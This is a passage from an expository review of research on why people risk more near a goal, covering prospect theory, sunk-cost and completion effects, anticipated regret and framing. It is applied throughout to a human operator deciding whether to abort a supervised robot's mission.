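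Jarecki and Rieskamp had 59 people play longer games of this kind. Each of the 63 rounds had a points target and five choices between two gambles. Participants chose the riskier gamble 29 percent of the time when the target was 20 points, 17 percent when it was 24, and 75 percent when it was 40. Three quarters of all choices matched the strategy that gave the best chance of reaching the target, although that strategy is laborious to calculate exactly.

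Jarecki and Rieskamp also proposed a version of prospect theory in which the reference point moves. It is the average number of points the player still needs from each remaining choice. With a target of 40 and five choices, the reference point starts at 8. A player who has 24 points after three choices still needs 8 from each of the last two, so the reference point hasn't changed. A player with 30 points needs only 5 from each, sees most results as gains and should become cautious. One with 18 points needs 11 from each and should gamble. In this model, falling behind schedule makes people take risks, while being close to the target with time to spare makes them cautious.

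This model best predicted a separate set of hypothetical choices for 37 of the 59 participants. A model based on the optimal strategy did best for 11, and random choice did best for the other 11. In those hypothetical choices, the researchers varied the points already collected, the target and the number of choices left. This changed both how near the target was and how likely each option was to reach it, so the results do not isolate an effect of nearness.

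*Decision-Making Under Risk* (Yang, 2005) reports three experiments in which undergraduates at the University of Georgia played an investment game. In the part of the game that involved gains, participants sought more risk as their wealth grew, but this preference reversed when they were very close to the goal. The reversal might reflect a change in attitude, or it might occur because a player just short of a financial target needs a different gamble from one far below it.

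The main difficulty in applying these games to an abort is that both options in the games could reach the goal, whereas the robot's operator gives up the goal by aborting. Expecting to succeed therefore gives the operator no reason to abort. The cautious prediction applies when the operator has a slower, safer way to finish, such as stopping to let the motor cool. For example, an airline crew close to its destination with plenty of fuel can circle until a storm passes, but a crew that is equally close and short of fuel must either land now or go elsewhere. According to the energy-budget rule, the first crew should wait, and the second should try to land if arriving were all that mattered to it.

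### Trying harder and risking more

The finding that people speed up near a goal is much older than prospect theory. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed the goal-gradient hypothesis in 1932, and observed that rats in a maze run faster as they near the food. *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, by Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng, extends this to customers with loyalty cards, who buy more often as they approach a reward. In the model that fits their findings, effort depends on relative proximity, measured by the share of the original distance that remains. An operator should therefore put in more effort when a robot has two segments left out of forty than when it has two left out of ten.

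A rat that runs faster as it nears a goal is not accepting a greater chance of loss. Extra effort near the goal might even reduce risk, if the operator uses it to watch the motor temperature more closely. The gradient would raise the acceptance threshold only if people work harder because they value the goal more as they approach it. For example, if the finished inspection came to feel worth 200 units instead of 100, the expected-value threshold would rise from 33 to 50 percent. But people could also speed up because each step now seems to achieve more, as in the "stuck in the middle" account, and that gives them no reason to take more risk with the robot.

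Becker and van der Pligt (2015) come closer to the question in *Forcing your luck*. Their three studies also found the gradient in games of chance, where extra effort cannot improve the result. This suggests that the usefulness of effort is not the only reason people try harder near a goal. But trying harder is not the same as accepting worse odds. To connect the gradient with risk, an experimenter would have to offer people a sure alternative at different distances from the goal and find the chance of loss at which they take it.

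### Pilots who see a diversion as a gain or a loss

Pilots flying by sight into bad weather face a choice much like the robot operator's. Prospect theory predicts that a pilot who thinks of diverting as wasted time, money and effort will tend to gamble on getting through, while one who thinks of it as safety gained will tend to divert. O'Hare and Smitheram tested this in 1995 with a simulated cross-country flight into deteriorating conditions, describing the decision to some pilots in terms of gains and to others in terms of losses. Pilots given the gain description were less likely to press on, as predicted. The pilots also rated eight personal and social influences on the decision, and factors concerning themselves mattered more than those concerning other people.

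Walmsley and Gilbey returned to the theory in a 2020 study of how financial and time considerations affect pilots' risk-taking in bad weather. Such considerations can change both what a pilot stands to lose by diverting and the point from which the pilot counts losses. A pilot who will lose a day's pay by diverting has a real reason to value arrival more, at any distance from the airport.

Legal scholars have also taken up the idea. In *VFR Into IMC Through the Lens of Behavioral Economics*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) list prospect theory, overconfidence and poor assessment of the environment as explanations for why pilots flying by sight enter cloud. They want aviation regulators to take account of such biases, but acknowledge that researchers have done little work of this kind on pilots.

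Framing experiments show that a reference point can influence the decision. They don't show that getting closer to the destination changes the reference point, because the experimenter changes it through the wording. Wording that dwells on safety can also remind pilots of the danger and raise their estimate of it, unless the experimenter states the chance of loss.

The level of risk also matters. For the robot, the threshold is 30 percent if everything saved counts as a gain and 38 percent if everything short of the goal counts as a loss. An operator who follows the formula exactly will choose differently under the two descriptions only when the chance of loss is between 30 and 38 percent. An experiment at 10 or 60 percent would find no effect of framing, even if the theory were correct.

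Framing can also lose its effect when people have an explicit target. In *How Goals Erase Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, Marbacher, Jarecki and Rieskamp (2021) gave 100 people games in which they either collected points to reach a target or tried to avoid falling below one as they lost points. The chances of success were the same in both versions, and participants chose the riskier option 48 to 49 percent of the time in each. The moving reference point best described 87 percent of participants. However, participants chose the riskier option only slightly more often for hard targets (50 percent) than for easy ones (48 percent). In the first of the five choices, they chose it less often when the target was harder.

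A similar study of people dividing their time between two goals did find an effect of framing. *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement* reports that Ballard and colleagues (2016) found that people trying to avoid two bad outcomes prioritised the more difficult goal more often than a reward-maximising strategy would. This is the riskier choice, which fits the prediction that people gamble when they face losses. The two results may differ because Marbacher and colleagues kept a numerical target on the screen, so participants knew exactly what they needed. Pilots have a destination but no such number, so framing may have more influence on what they regard as success.

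An experimenter could test whether nearness moves the reference point by comparing the two descriptions of a diversion at two distances from the destination, keeping the stated risk the same. If pilots start counting losses from arrival only as they get close, describing a diversion as a loss should make a large difference early in the flight and very little near the end, when they already see it as a loss. If the description has the same effect at both distances, there is no sign that progress has moved the reference point.

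## Effort already spent and distance still to go

An operator who has brought a robot through eight of ten segments may be reluctant to abort both because they have already put in a lot of work and because little remains. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define the sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. The completion effect is a stronger wish to continue because little remains to be done, regardless of the person's earlier investment. On a route of fixed length, nobody can tell the two effects apart, because each completed segment both adds to the effort invested and reduces the distance left.

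### Four missions that separate effort from distance

With routes of different lengths, an experimenter can vary one without the other. Suppose the robot reaches the flooded stretch after either two or eight segments, and has either two or eight still to go, counting the flooded one. As before, the water is the only danger and the operator knows the odds, so one who cares only about the robot and the inspection should have the same threshold in all four missions. The psychological hypotheses predict differences:

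| Segments covered | Segments left | If only past effort matters | If only the number left matters | If only the share left matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Low threshold | Low | Lowest (80% left) |
| 2 | 2 | Low | High | Middle (50% left) |
| 8 | 8 | High | Low | Middle (50% left) |
| 8 | 2 | High | High | Highest (20% left) |

Comparing segment three with segment nine on a ten-segment route cannot separate the hypotheses, because it uses only the top and bottom rows, where they all predict a rise. Missions with equal numbers of segments behind and ahead are more informative, but they cannot distinguish an effect of the share left from a mixture of sunk effort and number left, which could produce the same pattern. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to vary effort without changing the distance, for example by having some operators spend two hours preparing the robot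 and others ten minutes.

### Theatre tickets and an unwanted plane

Some of the clearest evidence for the sunk-cost effect comes from a study of season tickets at a university theatre. Arkes and Blumer had the first 60 buyers randomly charged $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Using a season ticket brings nobody closer to a goal, so completion cannot explain the difference. The evidence is modest, though, because each group had fewer than 20 people in the analysis, the differences were significant only in a one-sided test, and they were no longer significant in the second half of the season.

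Arkes and Blumer's best-known problem is closer to the robot operator's. Students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the money. When other students considered spending $1 million to start such a project, only 10 of 60 agreed. Arkes and Blumer attributed the gap to the money already spent, but the first project was also nearly finished. The two problems compare the top and bottom rows of the table.

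Students also rated a project's chances higher when money had already been spent on it. One group gave the nearly finished plane a 41 percent chance of financial success, while a separate group gave the new project 34 percent. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate encouraged people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue. Effort already spent might likewise lower an operator's estimate of the danger without changing their attitude to risk.

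### When researchers vary spending and completion separately

Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied the amount already spent and the percentage of work completed independently. In their first experiment, 582 business students played a company president with a $10 million budget for a material to protect submarines from sonar. The company had spent $1, $5 or $9 million, and the work was 10, 50 or 90 percent complete, though some students received only one of these figures or neither. The students' average stated probability of authorising the next million rose from 60 percent when the project was 10 percent complete to 72 percent when it was 90 percent complete, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The amount already spent had no significant effect.

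Spending did appear to matter when the question was whether to commit the whole remaining budget. Students who had spent $9 million put the probability at 60 percent, and those who had spent $1 million put it at 37 percent. But those who had spent more had only $1 million left to commit, while the others had $9 million. In a second experiment, with 226 students, Conlon and Garland removed this difference by leaving the budget out or by setting it so that $9 million always remained. A competitor already had a better product in every version. These were the average probabilities of authorising the next million:

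| | 10 percent complete | 90 percent complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million spent | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million spent | 39% | 58% |

Completion raised the probability by 19 percentage points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, and spending made almost no difference. Whether students were responsible for the original investment also made no significant difference.

The left-hand column is weaker evidence against a sunk-cost effect than it seems, because past spending also shows how expensive progress is. At the same rate, finishing a project that is a tenth done would cost another $81 million if the first tenth cost $9 million, but only $9 million if it cost $1 million. Students who considered only future costs should have been much less willing to continue the expensive project, so a sunk-cost effect may have offset that reluctance. The right-hand column is a better test because, at the past rate,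 another million would finish either project. The students who had spent $9 million were still no more willing to continue.

The completion effect in these experiments need not be a bias either. Spending a million dollars is more worthwhile if it finishes a product than if it leaves most of the work undone. Similarly, if supervision is tiring, an operator has more reason to risk the robot near the end of a mission. Suppose supervising each segment takes effort equivalent to 5 units, and the operator is spared the remaining effort if the robot is lost in the flooded stretch. With nine segments left, a successful crossing is worth 255 units after subtracting the work still to come, and the threshold is 22 percent. With one segment left, the crossing is worth 295 units and the threshold is 32 percent. To isolate a purely psychological completion effect, an experimenter must therefore hold both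 the remaining work and the remaining danger constant.

The pattern holds beyond American business students. In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) found that completion strongly affected investment intentions among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students, but they found no typical sunk-cost effect. In *Looking forward and looking back*, Moon (2001) proposed that sunk costs and the need to complete act at the same time, each on its own and in combination, rather than one replacing the other. Moon tested this on the responses of 340 participants.

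### How large the sunk-cost effect is

Organisational researchers study these effects as part of escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation, covers more than 35 years of research and a variety of explanations. Sunk cost is only one of them, so escalation alone is not evidence of the sunk-cost effect.

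The largest analysis specific to sunk money, *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), combined about 100 results. On average, a larger past investment raised people's preference for the option they had paid for by half a standard deviation. Roth and colleagues separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from progress decisions, like the robot operator's, in which a project needs more resources before it yields anything. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations for progress decisions and 0.58 for decisions about use, a difference that could be due to chance. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger in information technology projects.

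These averages are hard to reconcile with the flat rows in Conlon and Garland's results. Many experiments may have let completion rise with spending, as the radar problem did. If so, studies with poor controls should show larger effects. For progress decisions, however, Roth and colleagues found that studies that left confounding factors uncontrolled tended to show smaller effects, although the difference was not statistically significant. The results also varied much more than chance would produce. In one computer game they describe, players searching islands for treasure mostly ignored what they had paid to sail there. An average of 0.44 therefore gives little idea of what to expect from an operator watching a robot.

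### Whether time and effort behave like money

Operators mostly spend time and attention, which people may not track as they do money. Soman reported in 2001 that the sunk-cost effect was weaker for time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three of Soman's studies in a preregistered replication with 821 Americans. When participants chose between two tickets, money already spent again influenced them more than time already spent. When they chose which project to work on, both influenced them. The effect was 0.32 for time and 0.23 for money, where 0 means no association, whereas Soman had found only 0.02 for time. Whether time already spent influences people as money does seems to depend on the decision.

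The evidence on effort is also mixed. In 2009 Cunha and Caldieraro reported that people stuck with a product after working harder to choose it. But Otto tried three times to reproduce the result and failed, according to *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, argued that the effect of past effort is better studied in decisions about whether to continue a project, because someone who quits gets nothing for the earlier effort. They asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online whether to do difficult mental arithmetic to advance imaginary projects. Each project had a stated 40, 50 or 60 percent chance of success, which did not depend on the answers. Some projects required one problem and others two, and participants could abandon a two-problem project after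 the first. Participants were much more willing to do a problem if they had already done one for the same project.

This large difference could reflect both effort already spent and distance still to go. Participants deciding on a first problem know that another may follow, while the second is always the last. They also reach the second choice only in projects they have already accepted. Comparing second choices after hard and easy first problems holds distance constant, since one problem remains in either case. In that comparison, people who had solved a hard first problem were more willing to continue only when the next one was also hard. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that time spent, or confidence gained from a similar problem, may also have contributed.

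Foraging experiments control the remaining time better. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) analysed tasks in which mice and rats waited for food and people waited for short videos. If one person has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second delay and another 15 seconds of a 25-second delay, both have 10 seconds left. With the same time left, subjects who had waited longer were less likely to quit. The time remaining also mattered, and it interacted with the time already waited. Past waiting had an effect mainly when the remaining delay was longer than the subject would usually accept for that reward.

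Critics objected that anyone who accepts a 25-second delay probably wants the reward more to begin with. Redish and colleagues replied with a simulation in which agents accepted every offer and still appeared sensitive to past waiting. This shows that the pattern can arise without selection, but it does not rule selection out in real subjects. Operators who volunteer for a long mission may likewise care more about finishing it, so an experimenter should assign the routes at random.

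Persistence also grows with progress when people can calculate what they would lose by stopping. In Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, 30 people filled virtual nets with one kind of seafood and lost the contents if they switched to another. They persisted more than a near-optimal strategy would, and the excess grew with the share of the net they had filled. As the net filled, attractive alternatives lost influence on their choices faster than a collapse in the current catch did. Similarly, a robot operator near the end of a mission might still react to a failing motor but overlook a chance to stop and recharge. The excess persistence could reflect either the catch already made or the space left to fill, since one grew as the other shrank. *Building momentum* reduces the role of sunk costs by letting people keep their progress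 on a goal when they switch to another.

### Whether past effort should count

The argument against honouring sunk costs is that a decision can change only the future, so past spending should not make one option more attractive than another with the same future. Arkes and Blumer give the example of two friends with tickets to a football match in a blizzard. The one whose ticket was free stays at home, while the one who paid $12 wants to go, although the money is gone either way.

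Their explanation is that people do not want to appear wasteful. In another problem, students had to throw away one of two identical dinners. Of these students, 21 kept the one that had cost $5, 2 kept the one that had cost $3, and 66 had no preference. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced the results of two of three scenarios. If waste is what bothers the robot's operator, transmitting the findings from each segment should make an abort easier, because the earlier work would not be lost.

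Under prospect theory, past effort can raise the acceptance threshold. An operator who has done preparatory work worth 50 units, and still feels it as a loss, in effect judges outcomes against a reference point halfway between a safe robot and a finished inspection. That gives a threshold of 32 percent, compared with 19 percent for an operator who no longer feels the work as a loss. This would happen at any distance from the goal.

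Defenders of sunk costs reply that past events often affect future prospects. Eight safe segments, for instance, are evidence of the robot's reliability. Suppose its motor is equally likely to be sound, with a 2 percent chance of loss per segment, or faulty, with a 20 percent chance. The operator should estimate the risk in the next segment at 10 percent after one safe segment and at 5 percent after eight. The robot's survival justifies the lower estimate, not the operator's effort. Someone who has spent eight segments digging the robot out of mud has worked harder but has less reason for confidence. If the display gives an accurate chance of loss at the flooded stretch, the safe segments add no information about that risk.

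*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that a bias towards persisting may also help individuals by encouraging them to learn. An operator who finishes the mission learns how the robot copes with the last segments. If that knowledge is worth 20 units, reaching the goal is worth 120 and the threshold rises to about 38 percent. But the operator should count those 20 units from the start, so they don't justify accepting more risk after nine segments than after one.

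Reputation gives the operator a more personal reason to continue. Suppose an abort would lower the operator's standing by 30 units, and losing the robot would lower it by 60. The operator's threshold is then 36 percent, while the owner's is still 33. Harrison and Harrell (1993) found experimental support for this kind of conflict in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions*. When managers have private information and an incentive to shirk, continuing a failing project can be rational for them even though it looks irrational to their employer. Reputation would make the threshold rise with progress only if colleagues judged a late abort more harshly than an early one. The three studies in *The Consequences of Completion* link high completion to a willingness to hide negative information about a project, so an operator near the end might also be slow to report the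 overheating motor.

The remaining defence of counting effort already spent is that people who reconsider at every setback never finish anything. Suppose an operator tends to abort at harmless alarms, and the true risk over the whole route is 10 percent. Resolving to carry on is worth 270 units on average, against 200 for aborting. At a flooded stretch with a 50 percent chance of loss, carrying on would be worth only 150. The resolution is useful if it stops the operator aborting at false alarms, but it must still let the operator abort when the danger is real. At segment nine, it is worth keeping because of the value of finishing, not because eight segments are already covered.

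### Paying more and risking a loss

Most of these experiments measure willingness to invest, which differs from willingness to put an existing asset in danger. A manager who authorises another million pays a known sum for a chance of a product, whereas an operator who sends the robot into the water risks losing it when they could have kept it for certain. A very cautious person might do the first and refuse the second. If the money is almost sure to finish the project, paying it may even be the safer choice. Conlon and Garland's 72 percent is the students' own probability of authorising the money, and it doesn't measure the highest chance of loss they would accept.

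Participants' beliefs about the project may have changed in these studies too. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, students rated the competitor's threat at 67 out of 100 when their project was 10 percent complete and at 58 when it was 90 percent complete. The second experiment found no significant difference in these ratings. The studies did not state the odds of success, so participants could have been more willing to continue because they were more optimistic about the project.

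Real payments can also reverse the sunk cost bias. In a two-stage investment task, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022, *Sunk cost in investment decisions*) found that participants were less likely to continue the more they had already invested. The standard bias appeared only in hypothetical scenarios. Negrini and colleagues suggest that aversion to risk or to losses could explain the reversal. An operator who has already used up a lot of equipment might likewise become more protective of what is left. But hypothetical questions do not fully explain the bias, since Roth and colleagues found larger effects in surveys and field studies of progress decisions than in scenario experiments.

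Bogdanov and colleagues come closest to measuring an acceptance threshold, because they stated the chance of success at every choice. In their statistical model, having already solved a problem raised willingness to continue about as much as a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of success, so a participant who would start a project at a 50 percent chance of failure would continue one at 60 percent. However, participants whose project failed lost only their effort and a possible dollar, and the comparison does not separate effort spent from distance left. Flight-simulator tests of distance flown are closer to the operator's problem, because a pilot who continues risks the aircraft as well as the trip.

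## Expected regret at giving up just short of the goal

Besides the effort already spent, an operator may consider how an abort will feel. Someone who stops the robot one segment from the end may expect to keep wondering whether it would have made it. Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if the option they reject turns out to have been better. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), Bell explored the idea that people will give up some money to avoid this feeling. In *Regret theory* (1982), Loomes and Sugden built a theory of choice on the same idea, in which people value an outcome partly for itself and partly by comparison with what the rejected option would have brought in the same circumstances.

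*Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* (Hoelzl and Loewenstein, 2005) distinguishes disappointment, which comes from comparing a result with what better luck would have brought, from regret, which comes from comparing it with what another choice would have brought. An operator whose robot sinks in the flooded stretch may be disappointed that the water was so deep and also regret not aborting. An abort brings the robot home for certain, so it can cause regret but not disappointment in this sense. Fear of blame concerns what other people will think, so an operator can expect a reprimand for an abort that they will never regret. If nobody else could find out how the mission ended, the fear of blame should disappear but the regret should remain.

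### Regret at stopping and regret at carrying on

The operator at the flooded stretch may come to regret either choice. Research on product development uses the term "drop regret" for the regret of abandoning something that would have succeeded, and "keep regret" for the regret of continuing with something that fails. Suppose drop regret takes D units off the value of an abort whenever the robot would have got across, and keep regret takes K units off the outcome when the robot is lost. Continuing and aborting are then equally good on average when the chance of loss is

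(100 + D) / (300 + D + K).

With no regret, the threshold is 33 percent, as before. A drop regret of 60 units alone raises it to 44 percent, and a keep regret of 60 units alone lowers it to 28 percent. With both at 60 units, it is 38 percent.

At a one-third risk of losing the robot, an operator who aborts would have succeeded two times in three, while one who continues loses the robot one time in three. Regret over continuing therefore has to be twice as strong as regret over aborting for the two to balance. It may well be, since losing the robot leaves the operator 200 units worse off than aborting, while a needless abort forgoes only 100. If regret is proportional to the amount missed, the abort threshold stays at 33 percent however strong the feeling is.

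In the usual version of regret theory, however, regret grows faster than the amount missed. If it grew with the square of that amount, keep regret would be 120 units when drop regret was 30, and the threshold would fall to 29 percent. The theory therefore predicts a slightly more cautious operator for this robot. It also predicts the same threshold after one segment as after nine, unless being close to the goal strengthens drop regret more than keep regret.

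### Why a near miss might hurt more

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, described two travellers who share a car to the airport, get caught in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students who read the story, 96 percent thought Mr. Tees would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights and did. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this is because Mr. Tees can more easily imagine having arrived in time.

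An operator who aborts at segment nine is in much the same position as Mr. Tees. Norm theory, which Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986, extends the idea by proposing that people react more strongly to an event when it easily brings a better alternative to mind. If closeness to the goal raises drop regret from 20 to 60 units while keep regret stays at 60, the threshold rises from 32 to 38 percent. But an operator who loses the robot in the last segment may also find it easy to imagine having stopped in time, which would raise keep regret too. If closeness raises both regrets from 20 to 60 units, the threshold rises only from 35 to 38 percent.

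How easily people imagine an alternative seems to depend on how unusual the events were, as well as on distance. Kahneman and Tversky also told students about a Mr. Jones, killed when a truck hit his car at a junction, and asked how his family would complete the thought "if only". The route was changed in 33 answers when he had taken an unusual way home, but in only 8 when he had taken his normal route and left work early. Nobody imagined him reaching the junction two or three seconds sooner, which would also have saved him. People seem to imagine an unusual event away more readily than they imagine a change in a quantity such as time. An operator might therefore feel more regret after aborting at segment three because of a freak alarm than after aborting at segment nine because of ordinary wear.

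For both stories, the students judged how other people felt after the event, so their judgments don't show that anyone accepts worse odds to avoid a near miss.

An operator who can easily picture the robot finishing may also underestimate the risk, since Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people judge an outcome to be likely when they can readily picture a path to it. This effect would not require regret, and it might not be greatest near the goal. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that the plausibility of a scenario depends more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If so, an operator with eight fairly safe segments ahead could be more overconfident than one with two.

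*Clinging to Slim Chances* (Sarangee and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments, with 328 people, that offer some evidence on whether drop regret grows as a project advances. According to *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026), keep regret rose as bad news about a product accumulated, drop regret stayed constant, and commitment to the project declined. This counts against the idea that drop regret always grows as a project advances. However, the worsening news may have hidden an effect of progress, because people have less to regret in dropping a project that looks hopeless.

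### Whether the operator will find out

An operator who continues always learns how the mission ends, but one who aborts often never learns whether it would have succeeded, because nobody sends another robot into the water. The operator might still find out if a second robot crosses the same water, or if an engineer takes the motor apart and finds nothing wrong. Loomes and Sugden assumed that people learn the results of both options. If operators expect drop regret only when they will learn whether the mission would have succeeded, the threshold depends on the chance of finding out. With both regrets at 60 units, the threshold is 28 percent if that chance is zero, 31 percent if it is one in four, and 38 percent if finding out is certain. Anticipated regret makes this operator more cautious than the expected-value rule if the chance is below one half, and bolder if it is above.

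In 1996, Zeelenberg and colleagues tested the effect of expected feedback with 76 students in Amsterdam. The students set the prize of a safer gamble so that it seemed as attractive as a riskier one, then chose between the two. More of them took the risky gamble when they knew they would learn its result regardless of their choice than when they knew this about the safer one. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 441 Americans and found no such difference. Most participants chose the safer gamble under every feedback condition (79 percent overall). They had also rated it as clearly more attractive, despite setting the prize themselves, so feedback could change their choice only by outweighing a strong preference. But participants in the original study also tended to rate the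 safer gamble as more attractive.

*The role of anticipated regret in escalation of commitment* (Wong and Kwong, 2007) applied the idea to decisions about whether to persist with something that is going badly, in four experiments with 623 people. In one scenario, students in Hong Kong imagined waiting for a bus after betting that it would arrive soon. They were more willing to continue the bet if they would find out whether the bus came even after withdrawing, an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Willingness to persist also rose with net regret about withdrawal, which is the regret people expected from withdrawing wrongly minus the regret they expected from persisting wrongly.

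Dhanda and colleagues gave the bus scenario, with a $10 bet, to 568 Americans. Whether participants expected to learn the result explained 0.1 percent of the variation in willingness to continue, compared with 9 percent in the original study. Participants who had made the bet themselves and would learn the result expected more regret, on average, from staying in and losing (7.3 out of 10) than from withdrawing and then seeing the bus arrive (5.5). The replication's much larger sample makes it the better guide to how people answer this question, though an imaginary bet over a bus may not arouse much regret.

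Hoelzl and Loewenstein used real money. In each of 84 pairs, the first player had earned $5 and could spend it, 10 cents at a time, on drawing marbles from a cage. One of the 100 marbles was red and worth $7. Drawn marbles stayed out of the cage, so the chance of success improved with each draw. After 20 practice draws, the 67 players who had not yet won could stop at once or pay for up to 50 more. Some knew that if they quit, they would see what they would have drawn. These players were about half as likely to quit at any given point. When the second player was to start with a fresh cage, 7 of 17 players who expected feedback quit immediately, compared with 12 of 16 who did not. Playing on was worth $5.91 on average and quitting was worth $5, so expecting feedback didn't make players reckless.

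Regret may be only part of the explanation. Players in the feedback group also stayed to watch the second player, and feedback had more effect on people who habitually compare themselves with others. In some pairs, the second player took over the first player's cage. This made first players less likely to quit even when they would never see the result, and feedback then made no further difference. Envy of a successor could explain this, and an operator who hands a half-finished route to the next shift might feel it too. No player mentioned regret when asked afterwards for their reasons. The feedback result is still the best sign that expected feedback can change a risky choice, but it comes from a small sample and needs repeating at higher stakes.

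The marble game cannot show whether nearness has an effect of its own, because each draw both improved the odds and brought the player closer to the red marble. The flooded-stretch experiment avoids this problem, and researchers could extend it by telling half the operators that a second robot will try the crossing if they abort. If operators accept more risk near the goal because they expect to regret giving up, the difference in accepted risk between early and late crossings should be larger for those who expect to find out whether the crossing could be made.

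### Regret carried over from the last mission

Feedback on an earlier abort may affect an operator's next decision. In the first experiment by Nickel and colleagues, 126 innovation managers imagined that they had either launched a brake sensor that failed or held one back while a competitor succeeded with a similar product. They then considered funding an airbag sensor that was forecast to miss all its targets. Those who imagined holding back the brake sensor were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. An operator who aborts and then learns that the alarm was false might likewise let the robot continue next time.

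The evidence that regret causes this carry-over is weaker. In a second experiment, with 176 managers, those with higher drop regret were more willing to continue a failing project, and those with higher keep regret were less willing. But the managers rated their regret in the same survey as their decision, so they may have described feelings that justified the decision. The type of earlier mistake had no significant effect on either kind of regret across the whole group. It increased drop regret only among managers strongly oriented towards achievement.

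Expected regret can also be a poor forecast. In three experiments, *Before escalation* (Ku, 2008) found that people overestimated how much they would regret persisting too long and underestimated how long they would persist. An operator who feels sure before launch that the thought of a wrecked robot will make them stop in time may be overestimating their regret and may continue longer than they expect.

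### When the machine continues unless someone stops it

In supervised autonomy, continuing often requires nothing from the operator, while an abort requires a command. People usually expect more regret from an action that turns out badly than from a failure to act. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, describe a study by Zeelenberg and colleagues about two football coaches who both lose a match. In that study, 78 percent of participants thought the coach who had changed his team would feel more regret than the one who had not. When both teams had also lost their previous match, only 31 percent thought so. People expect a coach to do something after a bad result. An abort may therefore seem the more regrettable choice on a trouble-free mission, but doing nothing may be harder to excuse after a serious warning.

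Feldman and Wong tested a similar idea in four experiments with 776 participants, using a version of Arkes and Blumer's radar problem with half the budget spent. For some participants the project would continue unless they stopped it, and for others it would end unless they authorised more money. In the first experiment, willingness to continue averaged 40 out of 100 when the project continued by default and 57 when continuing required action. The difference across all four experiments was 0.37 standard deviations. By analogy, an operator may be more willing to abort a mission when the robot keeps moving after a warning than when it halts and needs permission to continue.

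The analogy is imperfect because Feldman and Wong's participants had to give an answer. A real operator can put off deciding, and a robot that keeps moving will reach the water in the meantime. Regret also may not explain the effect. In the fourth experiment, participants predicted how they would feel about each outcome. Those for whom continuing required action expected more joy if the project succeeded, but expected regret did not differ significantly between the groups.

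### Regret in work with robots

Engineers have begun to use regret theory in systems where people back up robots. *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory* (2018) considers a warehouse where a robot can either try to pick up an item, with a known chance of success, or call a human worker at a fixed cost. It aims to measure how regret affects a person's preference between the two. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019) simulates ten robots and one human, using measurements from one earlier participant. When the robots had accurate sensors and the cost of human help was low, they called for help 970 times under the regret model and 349 times under a rule based on expected value. When sensors were poor and the cost of help was high, the regret model produced shorter queues for help.

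The same person's regret therefore made the robots more cautious in one setting and apparently bolder in the other, which can happen whenever both choices can cause regret. But the simulation results follow from a formula and are not observations of how an operator behaves when a mission is nearly over. Neither robot study varies the distance to a goal, and none of the experiments on feedback or default options varies it separately from the odds.

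## How the remaining battery, time or risk allowance is described

Operators usually learn about a danger or a shortage from a display, and the display's designer has to choose how to describe it. Researchers call several of these choices "framing", although they work differently. A designer can state the same odds as success or as failure, such as a 60 percent chance of crossing the water or a 40 percent chance of sinking in it. A supply can appear as the amount used or the amount remaining. In both cases the operator gets the same information, because either figure can be worked out from the other. A designer can also show the risk for the next segment or for the whole mission. These are different numbers, and converting one to the other takes some arithmetic.

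### First-aid kits and rock samples

De Souza, Chanel and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, studied the wording of odds and the use of supplies together. Twenty graduate students each supervised three simulated drones. One group had eight first-aid kits for earthquake victims, and the other had eight containers for rock samples on Mars. Both groups used the same screen. After a practice run, each participant carried out ten missions of about three minutes. Ten times per mission, a drone sent a message about a find, and the participant had ten seconds to say yes or no to using a kit or container. No reply counted as no. The message gave either the chance that a kit would be useful or the chance that it would be wasted (for rocks, the chance of a good or a bad one). Participants never learned how many victims they had helped or how many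 good rocks they had collected.

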